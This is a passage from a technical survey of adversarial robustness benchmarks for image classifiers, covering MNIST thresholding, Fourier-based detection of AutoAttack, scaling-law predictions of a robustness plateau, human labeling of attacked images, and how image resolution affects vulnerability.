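The threshold removes the attack completely before classification for any budget below 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. One of its two channels computes $\max(0, x-\varepsilon)$ for each pixel $x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a black pixel gives 0 whether or not the attacker raises it to 0.1. This change alone brought the network close to the best published robustness against attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.1. The same kind of layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

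A network can also learn thresholding by itself. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network produced three copies of the image, each thresholded at a different level. When they hard-coded this and other features of the network without adversarial training, the result was not robust. Schmidt and colleagues had more success with a fixed layer, possibly because they used a budget of 0.1, which is much easier to resist than the 0.3 that researchers often use on MNIST.

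A high $\ell_\infty$ score on MNIST may therefore reflect a trick that doesn't work on photographs, and may not even mean that the model is broadly robust on MNIST. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) considered the dataset "far from being solved", because every existing model could still be fooled by changes that were small or made no sense to people. Their own model, which classifies an image by estimating how well each digit class could have generated it, did better against attacks in several norms.

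Thresholding can also make a model ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes altered digits that people read as a different digit but that rounding makes identical to the originals. The model confidently gives them the original label. A benchmark counts this answer as correct, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label.

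MNIST's faults don't directly discredit CIFAR-10, whose images have no black border and whose pixels are not mostly black or white. Those faults are a reason to look for similar ones in CIFAR-10, but critics still have to find them.

### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that RobustBench is a poor guide to practice. They claim that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that even a simple detector detects nearly all of the altered images, while other attacks succeed as often and are much harder to detect. They also claim that results on CIFAR-10 do not generalise to larger images, because gradient attacks become even easier to detect as resolution rises.

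Their detector, which Harder and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the Fourier transform. This describes an image as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture to fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. For one colour channel $X$ of an $N \times N$ image, the strength of the wave with frequencies $l$ and $k$ is

$$|\mathcal{F}(X)(l,k)| = \Big|\sum_{m,n} e^{-2\pi i\,(lm+kn)/N}\,X(m,n)\Big|$$

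Changes that look like scattered noise in an image can clearly alter the strengths of its spatial frequencies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these strengths, 1,024 for each colour. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learns to use them to separate clean images from attacked ones. This black-box version of the detector uses only the image, while a white-box version applies the same frequency transform to the network's internal activations.

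Lorenz and colleagues measure an attack by its success rate under detection (ASRD):

$$\text{ASRD} = \text{ASR} \times \text{FNR}$$

ASR, the attack success rate, is the share of all test images on which the attack succeeds, and FNR is the share of attacked images that the detector misses. For example, AutoAttack at 2/255 succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images, and the detector missed 10.3% of the attacked images, so the ASRD is 9.8%.

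The table shows ASRD for the black-box detector with a random forest. DeepFool, like C&W, searches for a small change just big enough to alter the model's answer.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 9.8% | 45.7% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
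| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 14.9% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| C&W | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 51.7% |

The first row supports both claims. AutoAttack at 8/255 almost never evades the detector on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it succeeds less often as the images get larger. Against C&W and DeepFool, the detector misses about half of the attacked images, which is close to what random guessing would miss.

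Results at smaller perturbation budgets weaken the argument. C&W and DeepFool minimize the change to the image, while AutoAttack can use the whole budget on every pixel. On ImageNet, AutoAttack at 1/255 or 2/255 evades the black-box detector about as often as C&W and still fools the network on at least 98% of images. The effect of resolution also nearly disappears at these budgets. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, and at that budget ASRD is 17% to 27%.

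Other results support Lorenz and colleagues even at small perturbation budgets. AutoAttack's ASRD on CIFAR-10 never exceeds 15%, because at 1/255 the attack succeeds on only 56% of images before detection. The white-box detector keeps AutoAttack's ASRD below 7% on ImageNet at 1/255 and 2/255, but it misses about half of C&W examples.

ASRD has a more basic problem, which is that it ignores false alarms. A detector that flagged every image would reduce the ASRD of any attack to 0%. Carlini and Wagner had warned about this in 2017 and asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1% of clean images. Lorenz and colleagues don't report false alarms directly, but they do give F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false alarm rate is

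$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2(1-\text{FNR})}{F_1} - (2-\text{FNR})$$

For AutoAttack at 8/255, the false alarm rate is about 8% on CIFAR-10, 34% on ImageNet at 32 pixels and 39% at 64. Even the lowest rate would be a burden in practice. If 100 out of 100,000 images were attacked, a detector with an 8% false alarm rate would flag all 100 along with about 8,000 clean images. At 39%, the system would reject so many clean images that few people would use it.

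The attacker in these experiments also made no attempt to avoid the detector. Carlini and Wagner class this as an attacker who does not know the detector exists, and their results from five years earlier showed that detecting such attacks proves little. An attacker who knew about the Fourier detector could penalise changes that strengthen the waves it detects. A random forest has no useful gradient, but the attacker could train a neural network to imitate it and attack that network instead.

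Finally, Lorenz and colleagues attacked ordinary networks without adversarial training. The models on RobustBench's leaderboard are adversarially trained, and fooling them usually takes a different kind of change to the image, often one that people can see. The experiments don't show how detectable those changes are. They also don't compare robust models, so they can't show that the leaderboard's ranking fails to carry over to larger images.

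Robust accuracy, which RobustBench is meant to measure, covers every change within the budget, so a detector that catches the change AutoAttack found may still miss another. Still, Lorenz and colleagues show that a computer can easily detect a full 8/255 change, even if a person hardly notices it. If a detector runs in front of the classifier, a real attacker therefore has less freedom than the one in the standard robust accuracy test.

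### A predicted limit near 90%

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked why robustness on CIFAR-10 remained unsolved. Models classified clean images almost perfectly by then, but the best robust accuracy was only 71%. Perhaps nobody had yet trained a large enough model on enough images. To find out, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data:

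$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. This version assumes that generated images are as good as real ones. For worse images, Bartoldson and colleagues adjust $B$ and $E$ according to FID, a standard measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images.

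The fitted values are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $E = 0.48$. With these exponents, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the product of $N$ and $D$, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much computation.

To turn loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their trained models:

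$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The lowest possible loss, 0.48, corresponds to 90% accuracy, which is the predicted plateau. The exact figure is uncertain. A second equation, which treats poor-quality data differently, puts the lowest loss at 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. With images from one of the best generators used, the lowest loss is 0.56 and the accuracy 84%. All three accuracies are well above any that were measured, so they depend on the curves keeping their shape far beyond the data.

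The scaling laws also indicated that the previous record holder had used too large a model and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a model with less than a third as many parameters, using the same amount of computation, and its robust accuracy was almost one point higher. Their largest model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They estimated that human-level robustness would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time, and concluded that progress would have to come from better training methods and architectures.

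Progress since then has been slow, and the leader in Bunzel's count is less than two points ahead of that model. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence because researchers may have stopped submitting models after 2024. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examined scaling for models with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. For models that limit how quickly the output can change with the input, adding generated images eventually helped less unless the model grew too. For models that classify many noisy copies of an image, estimated performance kept improving with more data.

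### Images that people get wrong

The plateau might come from an error in the scaling law, or some of the attacked images might be impossible to classify correctly. To test the second explanation, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, each assigned every attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people classified the attacked images in batches of 100 over several days, then classified the clean versions.

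On average, the three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21 points. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. For instance, a picture of a cat might now have the features of a bird. Most of the other invalid images were too unclear to recognise.

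To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the model had got right. They added the average number of correct human answers on the other 2,629, which comes to about 1,675:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

The 90.46% figure is very close to the 90% plateau, but the agreement may be partly luck. The assumption about the 7,371 images is generous, since people sometimes misclassify even clean CIFAR-10 images. Very few people were tested, and all of them worked on the project. AutoAttack also altered the images to fool the model, not people, so the figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

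The two figures could plausibly be connected, however. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attacks they used in training could also produce invalid images, including a horse that looked partly like a dog. If some training images no longer match their labels, a model can learn to assign every image its given label only by also learning to ignore real differences between classes.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect on a different model. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two images with changes of at most 8/255 and a short list of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the model did, though two images are only anecdotal evidence. Fort's main finding shows why it is important to check that an attack stayed within its budget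 before attributing such effects to the budget itself. An earlier attack on the same defence had started each round from the image changed in the previous round. Over 20 rounds, changes that should have stayed within 8/255 could reach 160/255, enough to hide the original picture under noise.

### What the last points of a score mean

Invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 points between the model's 73.71% score and 100%. The other 19 points, most of the gap, are mistakes on images that at least some people could still recognise. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273), and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

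This correction can only raise the score, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the model's mistakes. It also applies only to this model, since AutoAttack would change the images differently to fool another one. Researchers therefore can't delete the same 727 images from the test set and compare all models on the rest.

The problem matters more as scores rise. A model with 40% robust accuracy fails on many images that people recognise easily, and a better model can improve by getting those right. Near 90%, a further gain might mean that the model keeps the original label on images where the perturbation has changed what people see. It would then have the same fault as the thresholded MNIST model, but its leaderboard score would rise. Even today, a half-point lead at the top could come from how two models handle ambiguous images.

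Evidence from ImageNet shows that even the best robust models do not yet classify images much as people do, though deceptive images might suggest otherwise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models matched a person's choice about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing models, but one model could have done clearly better than the others, and none did. In a fairer test, 17 other RobustBench models that had played no part in creating the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

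A robustness score also leaves out how much accuracy a defence loses on clean images. Bunzel compared the ten most robust models on each dataset with the best undefended model trained without extra data. The average loss in clean accuracy was 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet, so someone who looked only at CIFAR-10 would greatly underestimate the loss on harder datasets. Part of the difference comes from the choice of architecture. Bunzel also compared all robust models with undefended models of the same architecture, where figures were available, and found average losses of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet models were also trained and tested against perturbations only half as large.

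### Is low resolution the cause?

Attacks can fool people on images much larger than 32 pixels across, so invalid images can't be blamed on low resolution alone. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports an experiment in which 119 people online saw altered ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine kinds of animal. When an adversarially trained model guided the changes, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size from an ordinary model had almost no effect.

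Results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste does not explain people's mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a particular wrong animal. People chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

These changes were much larger than a benchmark would allow, however. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values. An $\ell_2$ change of 30, spread evenly, moves each of them by

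$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077 \approx \frac{20}{255}$$

RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most about 6, a fifth of the budget Gaziv and colleagues used. Their results show that high resolution doesn't protect people from adversarial changes in general, but because of this difference in size, they don't show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many invalid images.

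Low resolution probably contributes to human error on CIFAR-10. The figures from Bartoldson and colleagues imply that people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images and about 89% of the clean versions. They got roughly 300 images wrong before any attack, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points of estimated human error. Some of those images may have bad labels, but others are probably too small and blurred to recognise.

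A small study can check whether people still recognise attacked images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people looked at photographs from ten ImageNet classes overlaid with geometric patterns, with 25 photographs for each level of difficulty. Average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, so these images were still valid. Because the patterns are a different kind of attack from small pixel changes, the result doesn't show whether images attacked within the standard budgets are also valid. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much invalid images affect benchmarks other than CIFAR-10. To separate resolution from the other causes, researchers would need to attack the same photographs at several sizes and ask people to label every version.

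## How image resolution changes adversarial vulnerability

Several groups have attacked the same images at different sizes, though without asking people to label the attacked images. In networks with ordinary training, larger images usually need a smaller change per pixel to fool the network. Whether that makes larger images more vulnerable depends on how the change is measured, and the two usual measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

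### The same budget on a larger image

A 224-pixel ImageNet picture has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image (150,528 and 3,072), so the same $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a much larger total change. If an attacker moves all $d$ values by the full $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the larger image. A perturbation of length 1.74 spread evenly over the larger image would change each value by only about 1.1/255.

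Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue for keeping the size of the perturbation per pixel value constant across resolutions. The perturbation's $\ell_2$ length then grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Resizing a photograph hardly alters its average squared pixel value, so the image's $\ell_2$ length grows at about the same rate and the ratio between the two lengths stays about the same. By this rule, RobustBench's $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 would become 3.5 at 224×224 pixels. The rule is only approximate, since the eye is more sensitive to some patterns than to others.

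RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 lies between the values given by the two ways of scaling, 8/255 and 1.1/255, and is best understood as a practical convention. ImageNet models have to tell 1,000 classes apart, and at 8/255 many would probably score too low for a useful ranking. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) also uses a smaller budget for ImageNet, 0.01 compared with 0.03 for CIFAR-10, on images rescaled to unit variance. Even at 4/255, the change to a 224-pixel image can be 3.5 times as long, in Euclidean distance, as the largest change allowed on CIFAR-10.

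Scores at different perturbation budgets can't be compared, because robust accuracy can fall very quickly as the budget grows. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Lorenz and colleagues attacked, doubling the budget from 1/255 to 2/255 raised AutoAttack's success rate from 56% to 94%. The rate of decline differs between models, so a model's score at 8/255 can't be calculated from its score at 4/255, and the attack has to be run again.

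### The square-root law

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the effect of image size to the way programmers set up networks. Their argument starts with a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$. To a first approximation, the loss changes by

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. All the terms are then positive, and the increase is

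$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

We can see how this sum grows with $d$ in a network with a single neuron, treating its output, $o = \sum_i w_i x_i$, as the loss. The gradient is then the list of weights. Before training, programmers normally set the weights randomly with a variance of $1/d$. This keeps the output about the same size however many inputs there are, because $d$ random terms with variances of about $1/d$ add up to a variance of about 1. Without a rule like this, signals would grow or fade from layer to layer, making deep networks very hard to train.

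A variance of $1/d$ means a typical weight of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The attack therefore adds up $d$ terms of size $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$:

$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

When images grow from CIFAR-10's size to 224×224, the model has 49 times as many weights, but the typical weight is only 7 times smaller (1/388 instead of 1/55). An adversarial perturbation with the same $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the output 7 times as far, while the output's normal size stays the same. Random noise with the same $\varepsilon$ moves the output by only about $\varepsilon$ at any image size, because its terms have different signs and mostly cancel.

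(Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to $d$ itself, because they did not allow for the shrinking weights.)

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same law for deep networks with standard random weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. A deep network has a huge number of paths from each input to the output, but the weights along each path shrink its contribution just enough to compensate. The result therefore depends only on $d$, not on the architecture. The proof applies to networks before training and does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

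Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is an exception because its weights are smaller than the rule prescribes. In a CIFAR-10 test with 20 networks per design, it made networks more robust at about the same clean accuracy, but by less than the theory predicted.

The law depends on the norm. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the most an attacker can add to the loss is $\varepsilon_2\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, and before training the $\ell_2$ length of the gradient does not grow with $d$. An attacker with a fixed $\ell_2$ budget therefore can't raise the loss more on a large image than on a small one. The whole factor of 7 comes from the increase in the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length from 1.74 to 12.2.

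### What training does to the law

Training could easily undo a property found in networks with random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no detail. The networks for all sizes had the same number of parameters, and their filters covered the same fraction of the image. They attacked the networks with PGD, limiting the perturbation to 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255.

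After ordinary training, clean accuracy was the same at every image size, but the gradients still grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and vulnerability rose with them. Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect of image size. As the training budget increased, the effect eventually disappeared, and all sizes reached the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The networks behaved as if they had first shrunk each picture to its original 32-pixel size. Larger budgets barely reduced clean accuracy at first, but it began to fall at about the point where the effect of size disappeared.

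Enlarged images are a special case because the extra pixels are copies, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which were 256 pixels a side and sorted into 12 broad classes. Vulnerability again increased with image size. With adversarial training, however, the networks achieved a much better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, presumably because the extra detail was useful. Shrinking every image before classifying it would therefore be a poor substitute for adversarial training.

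Ordinary training isn't enough, apparently because it makes the networks less sensitive only around the images they were trained on. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 training images, the gradients shrank until they no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. But on the test images, they still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, as they do before training.

Galloway and colleagues dispute that image size is inherently linked to vulnerability. They point out that Simon-Gabriel's networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's signals to a common mean and variance within every training batch. They trained small networks on enlarged MNIST digits with and without batch normalisation, and with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1.

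| Training | 28 pixels | 56 pixels | 84 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| Batch normalisation only | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Weight decay only | not given | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Both | not given | 66.2% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation was very harmful at every image size, but it can't be the only cause of the link between size and vulnerability, because accuracy also fell by 19 points without it. Weight decay removed the difference between 56 and 84 pixels, but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel's result that strong enough regularisation makes size irrelevant, and Galloway's method needs much less computation than adversarial training. However, both results come from images that gain no detail as they are enlarged, so they are weak evidence about real high-resolution photographs.

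### The explanation from geometry

Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space. On a sphere with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region that covers a reasonable share of the surface. So if a classifier gets even a small share of the points wrong, most of the points it gets right will have an error nearby.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples by training networks to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The PGD attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000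 random points were 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these points. If it gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 99%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33. The limit is then about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, 0.042 in 3,072 and 0.006 in 150,528. These distances are for a sphere of radius 1. An image's length grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and if the sphere's radius grew in the same way, the limit would be the same at every size. The geometric argument thus leads to the same result as the square-root law: the change per value shrinks, but the $\ell_2$ length does not.

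Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and even MNIST digits don't follow this limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the nearest error was on average only 1.3 away. MNIST's geometry would therefore allow a much more robust classifier with about the same error rate.

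Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. The probability that a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different answer is at least

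$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version uses the exponent as corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). $U$ is the highest probability density in the class, relative to a class spread evenly over all possible images. For an evenly spread class, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images. Spread equally over all pixel values, that change alters each value by 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 at 224 pixels.

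Images from an evenly spread class would look like random static, though, and real classes are far more concentrated. If the CIFAR-10 images of one class used only half the range of each colour value, they would fill $2^{-3072}$ of the space, so $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$. The formula would then give a negative probability, which is uninformative, until $\varepsilon$ reached about 26, equivalent to changing every value by 120/255. The formula is even weaker for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where it gives a negative number at 8/255 even when $U$ is 1.

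Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the number of dimensions is not the main cause. They consider an enlarged MNIST in which each pixel becomes a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. Any classifier for the small digits also works on the large ones if it shrinks them first, and enlarging the digits multiplies every $\ell_2$ distance by $b$. The best possible classifier at 56 pixels can therefore withstand twice as large an $\ell_2$ change as the best one at 28 pixels, which is the same change per pixel. In their experiments, adversarially trained networks behaved this way, while ordinary ones became less robust as the digits grew. They attribute most of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the greater complexity of photographs. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also describes geometry as a warning and probably not a sufficient explanation of practical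 adversarial examples.

### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided artificial enlargement by starting with large images and shrinking them to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

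For each dataset and image size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on images cleaned up by JPEG compression, and training on images cleaned up by a denoising network. This produced 192 networks, each trained on only one image size.

They first checked whether the geometric limit applies to such images. For each class, they measured the volume of a box just large enough to contain all its images, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a more concentrated class. Shafahi's limit then becomes

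$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma = \varepsilon^2/n$ is the mean squared change per value. In practice, the formula is informative only if $\pi\gamma$ is at least about as large as $\lambda$. For VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 1.82 at 64 and 2.91 at 96. At 64 pixels, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.58, which means changing a typical value by three quarters of its whole range. Real attacks needed a $\gamma$ of less than 0.001.

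The boxes may be too small, because the measurement needs more images than there are colour values. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reached the required number by adding flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies. Even so, $\lambda$ would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the limit to apply. Concentration means that the theorem can't explain why these networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two compact classes can still lie close together.

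Attacks nevertheless became easier as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a version of PGD that takes small $\ell_2$ steps and stops as soon as the network's answer changes. For each network, they recorded the mean squared pixel change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On VegSeed, this figure for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common type of network, fell from $2.42\times10^{-4}$ at 64 pixels to $1.00\times10^{-4}$ at 128, $7.36\times10^{-5}$ at 256 and $4.32\times10^{-5}$ at 400.

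The square root of the mean squared change gives the typical change per value, and multiplying that by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the $\ell_2$ length. A 64-pixel image has 12,288 values and a 400-pixel image has 480,000, so the lengths for VegSeed are

$$\sqrt{12{,}288 \times 2.42\times10^{-4}} \approx 1.7 \qquad \sqrt{480{,}000 \times 4.32\times10^{-5}} \approx 4.6$$

The table gives the same conversion for other ResNet-50 networks.

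| Dataset and training | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 64 pixels | $\ell_2$ length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, adversarial | 4.0/255 | 1.7/255 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, ordinary | 0.94/255 | 0.33/255 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, adversarial | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary | 0.67/255 | 0.06/255 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, adversarial | 1.8/255 | 0.12/255 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

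On the seed and food datasets, larger images are easier to attack if the budget limits the change per value, and harder if it limits the $\ell_2$ length. The square-root law predicts that the change per value needed for a successful attack would be 6.25 times smaller at 400 pixels, while its $\ell_2$ length would stay constant. The change per value actually fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, so size had a much weaker effect than in an untrained network. Adversarial training raised the change needed at every size but did not remove the effect of size, although it had done so on Simon-Gabriel's enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

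On ResynthDB, the larger images were more vulnerable by both measures, possibly because image generators leave their traces mostly in fine detail, which shrinking removes. A network given full-size images can use these faint traces, but an attacker can then erase or imitate them with very small changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly suggest that image size matters more when classification depends on weak cues.

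One of the four kinds of network uses CLIP, a pretrained image model that takes only 224-pixel images, so every image was resized before it reached the network. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the network after ordinary training still fell from $3.99\times10^{-6}$ at 64 pixels to $6.12\times10^{-7}$ at 400. CLIP's input size was constant, so it can't explain this fall. A more likely reason is that a larger image gives the attacker more choice. Any change to a 64-pixel image becomes smooth when the image is enlarged to 224, while a larger image can also hold fine patterns.

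These experiments used only $\ell_2$ attacks, and a typical change of 1.7/255 is an average over all the values, some of which changed more, so the results don't give robust accuracy at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget, as RobustBench does. Networks for larger images also tended to have higher clean accuracy, so they could still give more correct answers under very weak attacks.

Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and image size, but the best architecture varied. At 64 pixels on VegSeed, an adversarially trained EfficientNet withstood a mean squared change almost three times as large as ResNet-50 did, but ResNet-50 was ahead at 128, 256 and 400 pixels.

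Larger images also make it easier to force a particular wrong answer, relative to forcing any wrong answer. On VegSeed, a targeted attack on the most robust network needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change needed for a targeted attack should vanish in very high dimensions if classes are not too concentrated, but their measurements suggest that real classes are too concentrated.

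### Pixels that carry little information

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the images or the networks are the main cause. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) propose an explanation that involves both the images and the networks. An image's ambient dimension is the number of values it contains. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways its images vary, and it is far smaller. For CIFAR-10, three estimation methods give values between 9 and 32, compared with an ambient dimension of 3,072.

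A network learns what matters only from the variation in its training images. If every training image has the same grey border, the weights on the border pixels can take almost any values, because the border always adds a fixed amount to each neuron's signal. These weights cause no errors until an attacker changes the border, and then they can all shift the output towards the wrong answer. Haldar and colleagues call such changes off-manifold, because they move the image in directions in which real images don't vary. On-manifold changes follow the directions of real variation, and people will usually notice one that is large enough to alter the label.

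They proved for networks with two layers that off-manifold attacks get easier as the gap $g$ between the two dimensions widens. If the intrinsic dimension stays fixed and the differences between groups of images in the unused directions stay similar in total size, their upper limit on the $\ell_\infty$ change needed is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log g}{g}}$$

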